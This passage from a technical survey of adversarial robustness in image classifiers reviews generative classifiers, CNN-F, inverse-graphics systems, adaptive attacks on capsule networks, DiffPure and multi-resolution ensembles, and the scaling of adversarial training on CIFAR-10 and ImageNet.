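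ABS is also slow. It tries 8,000 starting points for each of the ten digits, which requires 80,000 drawings per image, and a version for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need eight million. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

### Keeping the encoder

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, avoided the long search by keeping the encoder at test time. (This is not the Li who led the work on ROCK.) For each class, the encoder proposes ten values of $z$, and the classifier averages how well they account for the image and the label together:

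$$\log p(x, y) \approx \log \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{p(x, z_k, y)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the encoder's tendency to propose some values more often than others.

The group compared several ways of connecting the image, the label and the hidden causes. Their generative models classified CIFAR-10 poorly, with clean accuracy below 50% for two of the designs, so the main test on photographs used only aeroplanes and frogs. It included the 1,577 test images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. The L-infinity attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 for digits and 0.05, or about 13/255, for photographs. The SPSA attack estimates slopes from the model's outputs.

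| How the model generates an image | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, SPSA | Photographs, PGD | Photographs, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes first; label and image each from the causes | 29.7% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| Label first, then causes; image from the causes | 7.4% | 71.0% | 67.9% | 96.4% |
| Causes first, then label; image from both | 4.0% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 96.4% |
| Label first, then causes; image from both | 2.3% | 55.9% | 67.3% | 96.3% |

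The design in the last row is closest to ABS. The generative designs generally did better than discriminative models built from similar components, and the best of them passed all information through the hidden causes. Li and colleagues treated SPSA's weakness as evidence against obfuscated gradients, but SPSA also performed badly against ROCK while other attacks succeeded.

The generative models could also reject images they assigned a low likelihood. This caught attacks of 0.3 or more on digits, but missed attacks of 0.1 on photographs that people could plainly see.

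The group ran its generative classifiers for all ten classes of CIFAR-10 on features from an ordinary pretrained network, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%. Tramèr and colleagues later designed an attack that reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these models to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Later work took up both approaches. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, returned to searching, but with one generator that takes the class as an input. They report better resistance to white-box attacks than networks with ordinary training, which are a weak baseline. Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, applied adversarial training to a generative classifier. It matched a comparable softmax network on perturbations up to the size used in training and did much better on larger ones.

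### The cost of accounting for everything

Digits are an unusually easy case for this approach, because a person who knows that a picture shows a 7 can guess most of its pixels. Knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't help predict the sofa behind it. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argue that generative classifiers fail on photographs for this reason.

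The models were flows, which turn an image into simple random noise by reversible steps and so give its exact probability. On CIFAR-10, a flow needed about 3.5 bits to encode each of an image's 3,072 values, or more than 10,000 bits per image, while choosing one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits. Using the label correctly therefore adds almost nothing to the training objective when a model is trained only to make the images probable, and such a model's clean accuracy was 56.8%. Giving classification extra weight raised accuracy to 83.2% but lowered the likelihood.

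Even then, a wrong label lowered an image's likelihood very little compared with the normal variation between images. To see how this might help an attacker, the group blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends were much less probable than real digits, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the detection threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs did, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the photographs.

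An attacker can therefore gradually change an image from one class to another without the model rejecting any image along the way. When Fetaya and colleagues adapted the Boundary Attack to avoid detection, it never succeeded on MNIST with perturbations of L2 length up to 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit.

They then pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The digits were still easy to classify, with 98% accuracy, but blended images now passed as real, as they had on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the problem comes from the variety of the backgrounds rather than the difficulty of telling the classes apart. It also turns the main argument for generative models, that they have to account for the whole image, into an argument against them, because nearly all of what they have to account for is something other than the object.

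Could a good enough model escape this? Fetaya and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect fit to the data is no guarantee. Their counterexample uses a ball of radius 1 and a thin shell around it. With numbers chosen for illustration, it works as follows:

- There are 100 dimensions, and the shell extends from radius 1 to radius 1.1.
- Class A puts 99% of its points in the shell and 1% in the ball. Class B puts 0.1% of its points in the ball and the rest far away. A point in the ball therefore belongs to A with odds of ten to one.
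- The model is exactly right about B, but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell together. In 100 dimensions, the ball is only 0.007% of that volume.

The model now favours B inside the ball by about fourteen to one. An attacker can take almost any point of class A, move it inwards by at most 0.1, and get a confident wrong answer. The model assigns the new point a higher likelihood than the original, so rejecting low-likelihood inputs would not stop the attack. Yet the model's distribution differs from the true one by only about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per example, because so few examples fall inside the ball that the error there barely affects training.

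A better likelihood score is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though this doesn't show that generative models of real photographs must have such regions. Whether likelihood indicates robustness has become a question again with classifiers built from diffusion models.

### Feedback inside an ordinary network

Another option is to add a generative model to a convolutional network instead of replacing it. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, took their inspiration from the brain, where many connections run from higher visual areas back to lower ones. In their network, CNN-F, information flows in both directions:

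1. The first few layers turn the image into features $h$.
2. The remaining layers predict a label. On the way, the network records which units were active and which position each pooling step selected.
3. A downward pass starts from the label and these records, and generates the features $g$ that such an image should have.
4. The network moves its features part of the way towards the generated ones, $h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(g - h)$, and predicts the label again.

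With $\eta = 0.1$, a feature with a value of 1 becomes 0.94 if the downward pass gives it a value of 0.4. The aim is for the label, the records and the features each to have the most probable value given the other two. Huang and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the upward pass performs Bayesian inference in the model that the downward pass defines. This required making the ReLU and pooling steps depend on the sign of the feedback.

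On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, CNN-F was more robust than the same network without feedback, and neither had adversarial training. Training CNN-F with more rounds of feedback made it more robust. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained both networks adversarially and attacked them with perturbations of size 8/255. They attacked CNN-F either through its first upward pass alone or through the whole computation.

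| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% |
| PGD, whole computation | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| SPSA, whole computation | 66.6% | 51.5% |

The headline gain is 6.6 percentage points, from 42.3% to 48.9%. On Fashion-MNIST with adversarial training, the gain was at most 2.5 points.

Even this gain is doubtful, given the SPSA results. Against the ordinary network, SPSA is much weaker than PGD and leaves accuracy 24 points higher, but against the whole of CNN-F the two attacks differ by only two points. The most likely explanation is that PGD was weaker than it could have been against CNN-F, because the altered ReLU and pooling steps have no exact gradient and Huang and colleagues had to approximate it. They say that these approximations, together with the depth of the repeated computation, weakened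 the attack on the whole network. An attack with better approximations might remove CNN-F's advantage.

Training also penalised CNN-F when the features it generated from an attacked image differed from those of the clean image. TRADES similarly penalises a network for giving different answers on the two images, but it needs no feedback, so part of CNN-F's gain may come from the penalty.

One of the group's side experiments counts against the idea that a model should account for the image itself. The best CNN-F generated features from fairly deep in the network's first stage. Extending the feedback closer to the pixels lowered robust accuracy from 48.9% to 46.0%.

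### Inferring a whole scene

Inverse graphics infers the objects in a scene and their shapes and positions, whereas the models so far infer a label and some numbers with no fixed meaning. It often uses a probabilistic graphics program, which makes random choices about a scene and then draws it. Inference searches for choices that would have drawn the observed image. *Inverse Graphics with Probabilistic CAD Models* (2014) applied this to flexible three-dimensional meshes. The random choices stretch, place and smoothly deform an object, or bend the skeleton of a human figure, and approximate inference recovers them from an image. The CAPTCHA solver of George and colleagues belongs to the same broad family, but it works with two-dimensional outlines.

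*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for real tabletops. It takes a colour image with a distance measurement for every pixel, and infers each object's position and orientation and which objects lie flat on which others. It stores each object's shape as a grid of small cubes, learned from as few as five images. The contacts form a tree, and with $N$ objects there are $(N+1)^{N-1}$ possible trees, which is 16 for three objects and 1,296 for five.

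Inference begins with a list of the objects present, which can come from a neural detector, and a rough estimate of where each one is. The system then proposes thousands of small random changes, such as shifting a box slightly or detaching a clamp from the table and attaching it to the box. For each proposal, it renders the distances a camera would measure and compares them with the distances actually measured. It keeps or rejects the proposal by a rule that favours more probable scenes.

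The comparison is deliberately forgiving. If the rendered scene consists of $K$ points $\tilde y_j$, the probability density of a measured point $y$ is

$$\frac{C}{B} + \frac{1-C}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbf{1}\big[\|y - \tilde y_j\| \le r\big]}{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3}$$

where $B$ is the volume of the scene and $C$ the share of measurements expected to be wrong. The sum counts the rendered points within a small radius $r$. A measurement far from all of them still has density $C/B$, so no single bad one can rule out the correct scene. Like the occluder model in compositional networks, this limits the damage from any one place in the image.

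Gothoskar and colleagues compared their system with DenseFusion, a neural network for estimating positions, on 2,949 real images. In one version of the test, they counted an estimate as correct if its average error was under half a centimetre. Their system placed a bowl correctly 93% of the time, compared with 50% for DenseFusion. For a large clamp, the figures were 68% and 25%, though DenseFusion did better on a few objects, including a tuna can. The group also used 2,000 synthetic images to test objects that were stacked, partly outside the picture or partly hidden by others. Inferring contacts helped most with stacks. For a stacked cracker box, it raised accuracy from 24% to 41%, compared with 16% for DenseFusion. The whole procedure was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

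None of these tests used a worst-case perturbation. The system also received the identity of every object, so it never had to distinguish a can from a box, which is the kind of recognition an adversarial example is meant to disrupt.

Because the comparison uses only distances, changing colours by 8/255 cannot affect the score of any scene. An attacker could still use such changes to fool a neural detector into listing the wrong objects, or a network like DenseFusion into making a bad first estimate. On ordinary images, the system often corrected large errors by DenseFusion. The group didn't test whether it could also correct errors chosen by an attacker, which would be worth doing. Recovering from a wrong list of objects would be harder, because the later steps move objects but don't rename them.

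*Bayes3D* (2023) removes the neural networks. It also takes a colour image with depth measurements, and it learns new objects in real time from a handful of views. It adds objects to its description of the scene one at a time, keeping a weighted set of candidate scenes at each step, a method called sequential Monte Carlo. Its scoring tolerates noisy measurements, which is useful to a robot, but as with GLOM, this is only weak evidence that it resists attack.

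To recognise an object, such a system would render every candidate and choose the one that fits best. Yuille and Kersten trace this render-and-compare approach to Shimon Ullman, who proposed aligning stored three-dimensional models with features found in the image. They say the approach was long held back because it lacked a realistic likelihood for real images, which modern image generators and game engines may now supply. Until one is available, a recogniser can avoid the problem by comparing edges, key points or learned features instead of pixels, though any neural network that finds them is again open to attack.

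## Does the robustness survive an attack designed against the model?

Tailored attacks matter more for structured models than for ordinary networks, because the steps that give these models their structure often obfuscate the gradient. ROCK's link check has no useful gradient, and if a model adds noise to its input, its gradient changes on every run. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also lists vanishing and exploding gradients as forms of obfuscation, and these may occur when gradients pass back through a long loop, such as a search for hidden causes.

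A model can mask its gradients even without such steps. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks whose only addition is a convolutional front end with a skip connection around it.

Capsule networks, diffusion purifiers and a recent multi-scale ensemble have all faced attacks that outsiders built around their particular mechanism.

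### Capsules under four attacks

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Michels, Uelwer and colleagues trained capsule and convolutional networks to almost the same clean accuracy on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, both reached 88.2%. The group then measured the average L2 length of the perturbation each attack needed, so a larger number means a more robust network.

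| Attack | Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Convolutional | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Capsule | 1.82 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | Convolutional | 1.07 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | Capsule | 2.02 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Boundary Attack | Convolutional | 3.07 | 1.24 | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Boundary Attack | Capsule | 3.26 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

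The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. DeepFool, which accepts any wrong class, treats the network as linear near the image, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats. A fourth attack searched for a single perturbation that would bring accuracy on many images below 50%, and the perturbation had to be larger for capsules on every dataset.

DeepFool probably overstates the robustness of capsule networks, which look about twice as robust as convolutional networks under this attack on the first three datasets. Carlini-Wagner targets one particular class, so it should need a larger perturbation than DeepFool, which accepts any wrong class. It always did on the convolutional networks, but on the capsule networks it needed a smaller one on three of the four datasets. DeepFool therefore missed closer adversarial examples, perhaps because routing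 makes a linear approximation poor.

Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are about as easy to fool as convolutional networks. Attacks also transferred between the two kinds of network. With the Boundary Attack, 9% to 26% of the adversarial examples made for one also fooled the other, depending on the dataset and the direction of transfer.

### Attacking the votes instead of the output

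Unlike those four attacks, the vote attack of Gu and colleagues was designed with knowledge of how capsules work. Their capsule network used a ResNet-18 to extract parts and reached 92.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. PGD at about 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the capsule network's to 17.3%.

The group suspected that routing was obscuring the gradient. Several rounds of routing are hard to replace with a smooth approximation, as Athalye's group had done for thermometer encoding, so they left routing out altogether. Every part already casts a separate vote for every class, so an attacker can average the $N$ votes for class $j$ with equal weight,

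$$\bar{\mathbf{v}}_j = g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\Big)$$

where $g$ is the squashing function, and treat the length of the result as the probability of the class. PGD attacks this simplified network, and the finished image then goes through the real one, with routing switched on.

Robust accuracy fell from 17.3% to 4.83%. On SVHN, with perturbations of about 12/255, it fell from 34.8% to 8.1%. The perturbations were about the same size as before, and the attack was only 12% faster, so most of the attack's improvement must come from a better gradient.

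An attack on the simplified network carried over to the full one because it lengthened the votes for the leading wrong class, and routing also gave those votes more weight.

The capsule network still did slightly better than the ordinary one (4.83% versus 0%), but Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust because it has more parameters and they expected a stronger attack to lower its score further.

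Detection by reconstruction also did poorly when the group tested it on Fashion-MNIST, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. When PGD attacked the votes and ignored the detector, 55% of all test images were misclassified and undetected. A second attack alternated between steps that fool the classifier and steps that reduce the reconstruction error, which raised the figure to 86%. The same attack reached 81% against a convolutional network with the same kind of detector, so capsules no longer had an advantage. Some of the undetected images visibly turned into the target class, as the detector's designers had hoped, but the group doesn't report how many.

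Adversarial training removes most of the remaining difference between the two kinds of network.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.5% | 43.9% | 87.9% | 36.1% |
| Capsules, trained on output attacks | 75.0% | 43.7% | 86.0% | 30.4% |
| Capsules, trained on output and vote attacks | 76.4% | 44.1% | 83.9% | 34.9% |

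The robust accuracy given for capsule networks is their accuracy under the vote attack. At best it matches the ResNet's robust accuracy, and the capsule networks' clean accuracy is three or four points lower than the ResNet's. Training on vote attacks alone doesn't work, because the network can adapt its routing to get around them.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

The best-known form of purification is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Like PixelDefend, it cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, but it uses a diffusion model to do so. It relies on what the diffusion model has learned about how natural images look, and it does not look for parts or objects.

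1. Add random noise to the image $x_0$, which may contain an attack: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows.
2. Run the diffusion model, which removes the noise a little at a time.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses the first 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise levels. With the standard noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. The noise should mask the attack, and the model should then recover much the same picture from the attacked image as from the clean one.

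Too much noise destroys the picture as well as the adversarial perturbation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that as they added more noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 noise levels and then fell.

### One defence, many measurements

DiffPure is awkward to attack because its output depends on dozens of passes through a large network, and storing them all to compute the gradient can take more memory than a graphics card has. It also draws new random noise on every run. Nie's group avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving an equation backwards in time. Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure had 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

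Later groups remeasured the robustness at the same perturbation budget. In the table, "draws" is the number of random runs over which the attacker averages each gradient.

| Evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, smaller classifier | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws, shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim, larger classifier | The same | 51.1% |
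| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.9% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws, full gradient | 45.8% |

The last three rows come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024). *ADBM* also lists a figure of 53.5% from the designers of the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

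Differences in gradient quality explain the largest part of the spread. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps so that the whole calculation fits in memory. Under the same PGD attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shortened purifier. Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest.

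Measured robustness also depends on the attack. With the shortened purifier, accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD, which is consistent with AutoAttack's known weakness against models that use randomness.

Averaging over draws accounts for much of the rest. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 20 steps of PGD, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 56.0% when the attacker used ten draws per step instead of one. But the effect levels off. When Li and colleagues doubled the draws to 40 and then doubled the steps to 400, accuracy stayed within half a point of 45.8%.

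Small differences between the figures, such as those among 45.8%, 46.8% and 48.9%, could easily be due to sampling error. Two of the three groups used 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points.

### How much is left, and compared with what?

Even 46% is far above the 0% of an undefended classifier, but adversarial training does better against the kind of attack used in training. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained network as large as DiffPure's smaller classifier kept 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they put a purifier in front of another adversarially trained network, its robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2%.

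Purification is more attractive when the type of perturbation is unknown. Li and colleagues tested a network trained against L-infinity attacks under other norms as well. Its accuracy was 70.7% under L-infinity attacks but only 29.0% under L2 attacks at a distance of 1. A faster, five-step version of the purification method DiffPure reached 42.2% and 60.8%, respectively.

Some methods related to DiffPure did much worse. One steers the cleaned image towards the input to preserve its content. Its robust accuracy was 75.6% under an attack that treated the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass, but 24.1% when Lee and Kim used gradients from a shortened version of the purifier. With a different measure of similarity to the input, it was 6.9%. When the input has been attacked, steering towards it presumably preserves the attack as well.

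### Does the purifier remove the attack or dodge it?

Liu and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the purifier's robustness, that noise removes the perturbation's effect, by telling the attacker in advance which random numbers the purifier would draw. If this were the main reason for the robustness, knowing the numbers should not help the attacker much.

A purifier that draws noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. A purifier that also draws noise at every denoising step kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all the noise. Evidently, perturbations that work against a particular set of draws survive purification. An attacker who averages over draws finds a direction that works fairly well against all of them but is rarely the best one against any particular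 draw.

A real attacker usually can't predict the random numbers, so the randomness still protects the model. The protection is weaker if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an attacked image gets past a purifier in 20% of runs, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

Both groups then improved purifiers by training the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. Under the longer attack, Liu's version raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8%, and Li's raised the accuracy of the five-step version from 42.2% to 47.7%. These gains come from a form of adversarial training applied to the purifier instead of the classifier.

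Image compression gives a cleaner test because it can discard a perturbation without using randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet photographs through learned compression models before classifying them with an ordinary ResNet-50. Two of the compression models could be set to favor either a realistic-looking image or a close match to the original. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy under adaptive attacks was 21% with the realistic setting and 9% to 12% with the close-match setting.

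The group argues that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. They also tried replacing the compressor's gradient with the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. But their attacks normally used only ten steps of PGD, so the 21% may well fall under a longer attack.

### An ensemble modelled on eye movements

People's eyes constantly make small jumps, so the brain never has to rely on a single fixed view. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, imitated this by giving a classifier a stack of copies of the image, each shrunk to a different resolution, mixed with noise, enlarged again and mixed with more noise. They also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer mostly fails to change the kind of features its earlier layers produce. When an attacked network labels a picture of a dog as a car, for example, its intermediate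 features are still mostly dog-like. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the results.

Their rule for combining them, CrossMax, stops one deceived layer from outvoting the rest. Suppose three layers give the following scores:

| Layer | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 2 |
| Third, fooled | 0 | 20 |

A plain average gives 3 for "dog" and 8.3 for "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which is zero for both classes here. Finally, it scores each class by one of the upper values in its column, here the second highest. "Dog" gets 0 and "car" gets −2, so CrossMax correctly chooses "dog".

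The designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training. They also found that attacks on the ensemble changed images in ways people could interpret. When they started from a plain grey square and changed its pixels to raise the score of a class, they got a picture with features of that class.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the ensemble with the designers' released code and first tested the original attack. They retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the altered model. The attack found the example only 60% of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples cannot show that a model has few of them.

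They then strengthened the attack in stages at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred to the real model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

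The largest single drop in robustness on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack, much as Gu's group had removed routing. CrossMax and routing both determine which internal votes count, and both attacks worked better when they treated all the votes equally.

The figures come from 100 test images and have a margin of error of a few percentage points. They also correct a mistake in the first version of the evaluation, which ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's limit from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image, so the changes could add up. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that when attacks stay within the limit, the ensemble keeps some robustness and successful attacks often change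 the image in ways people recognise.

Zhang and colleagues thanked him for finding the bug and published the corrected figures above. The ensemble keeps some robustness, but far less than its designers claimed, and less than Mądry's adversarially trained network had in 2017. Only some of the successful perturbations are interpretable, such as one that turns a cat into a dog.

The result also weakens an argument for the geometric view. Salvatore's group found that optimising an image from noise using a robust network produces recognisable animals. The ensemble also produces recognisable pictures, but an attacker who starts from a photograph can still fool it nearly nine times in ten on CIFAR-10. Recognisable pictures are therefore weak evidence that a model resists small changes to an image.

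### Which other structured models have faced such a test?

The models from earlier sections vary a great deal in how hard anyone has tried to break them.

| Model | What may hinder gradients | Attacks designed against it |
|---|---|---|
| ROCK | A link check that switches between 0 and 1 | Five by its designers, none aimed at the places where parts meet |
| Sitawarin's part models | Nothing obvious | The designers attacked the part labels and did no better than AutoAttack |
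| ABS | A search for hidden causes | One by its designers, who released the model for others to attack |
| Generative classifiers of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | Random samples of hidden causes | Tramèr's group reduced the strongest to below 5% |
| CNN-F | Altered ReLU and pooling steps, repeated passes | The designers approximated the gradient, and PGD was barely stronger than SPSA |
| 3DP3 | Random proposals that it keeps or rejects | Its designers tested no adversarial perturbations |

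Robust accuracy fell sharply whenever outsiders designed the attack, as it did for capsules, DiffPure, the ensemble and the generative classifiers. These cases aren't a fair sample, since researchers pick promising targets and seldom publish attacks that fail. They are still a good reason to trust a robustness figure less when only the model's designers have tested it, especially for ROCK, ABS and CNN-F, where something obstructs the gradient. Sitawarin's models warrant less doubt, but their robustness comes from adversarial training.

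Räber and colleagues make the same complaint about Lee and Kim, who proposed a better purifier and measured its robustness at 55.8% using the attack that had defeated DiffPure, rather than designing a new attack for the new defence.

### When a costly attack is protection enough

Defenders can reply that a model doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, and that an attack requiring a lot of computation will deter many people. Purification can take a lot of computation to attack. Liu and colleagues' longer attack on 1,024 ImageNet photographs took about seven days on eight graphics cards, or about 1.3 hours of one card's time per image. They argue that attacking larger images will take even more.

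The reply is strongest when the attacker can't see inside the system. Li and colleagues attacked classifiers of house numbers using only their outputs. After Square Attack had run 5,000 search steps per image, DiffPure's accuracy was 92.2%, and the best adversarially trained network's was 67.2%. The computation an attack needs also protects a system when the attack has to work within seconds, as on live video, or on thousands of different images.

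Purification protects much less if the attacker can develop perturbations on a simplified purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations against a purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers without using those purifiers' gradients or outputs. At 4/255, PGD on the classifier alone fooled DiffPure 6.0% of the time. The perturbations from the three-step purifier fooled it 63.6% of the time and took 2.3 minutes per image to compute. The attacker did know the classifier behind the purifier, so a system that kept both secret would be harder to fool.

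Defending also takes computing time, because a purifier has to clean every image it receives. An attacker works only on the images worth attacking, so someone who needs to get one picture past a filter can spend a whole day preparing it.

Part of DiffPure's robustness doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to run or attack. Li and colleagues reduced the denoising from 100 steps to one, using a sampler that adds no noise as it denoises. The one-step version takes far less computation to run and attack, but robust accuracy hardly changed, from 41.2% to 41.4%.

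## Do part labels add anything to adversarial training?

Nearly all the robustness of Sitawarin's part models came from adversarial training, and ROCK's lead over ordinary networks shrank when all the networks were trained adversarially. Part labels are therefore useful as a defence only if they add robustness beyond what adversarial training achieves without them. The early tests used small datasets because too few objects had labelled parts. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* describes part labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which allow a test at the usual scale.

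### The record on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 45.8% for Mądry's network in 2017 to 75.28% for the leader on RobustBench. Much of the improvement comes from training on millions of extra images, which researchers generate with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues measured how much this helps. They adversarially trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. Its accuracy under attack was 56.9% after training on real images alone, 73.6% on generated images alone, and 73.8% on nine generated images for every real one. Their best model, a larger transformer trained for longer, had an accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.8% on clean images.

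Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% with a wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer. It saw 500 million training examples, seven in eight of them generated. The record-holder has the same architecture plus one addition from *MeanSparse* (2024), which needs no new adversarial training. Before each activation function, the network compares every value $x$ with its channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set:

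$$x \;\to\; \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |x-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, a value of 2.15 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays as it is. This removes small changes near the mean, where an attacker could otherwise accumulate many of them. The slope is also zero there, which can hinder gradient attacks, as thermometer encoding did.

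### The record on ImageNet

The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's audit of RobustBench uses the same addition and reaches 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. But the newest models in that ranking date from 2024, and it leaves out a stronger one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier models. Most of its training images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The model reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

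Training on that many images is practical only with shortcuts. The group trained mostly on images shrunk to 84 pixels across, with two attack steps per image, and finished briefly on full-size images with three steps. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. The web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a similar staged procedure for a model that supplies the visual input to a chatbot. The largest version took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

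Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison of networks with exactly the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones scored an average of 7.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary ones on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points lower on clean ImageNet images.

### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict the limit with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. They trained wide ResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and modelled the loss as

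$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. The group let $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images resembled real ones, since better generators gave more robust networks.

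According to the fitted formula, extra training computation should go about equally to a larger network and more data. With 100 times the computation, the best choice is a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous best one did about one point better with the same training computation.

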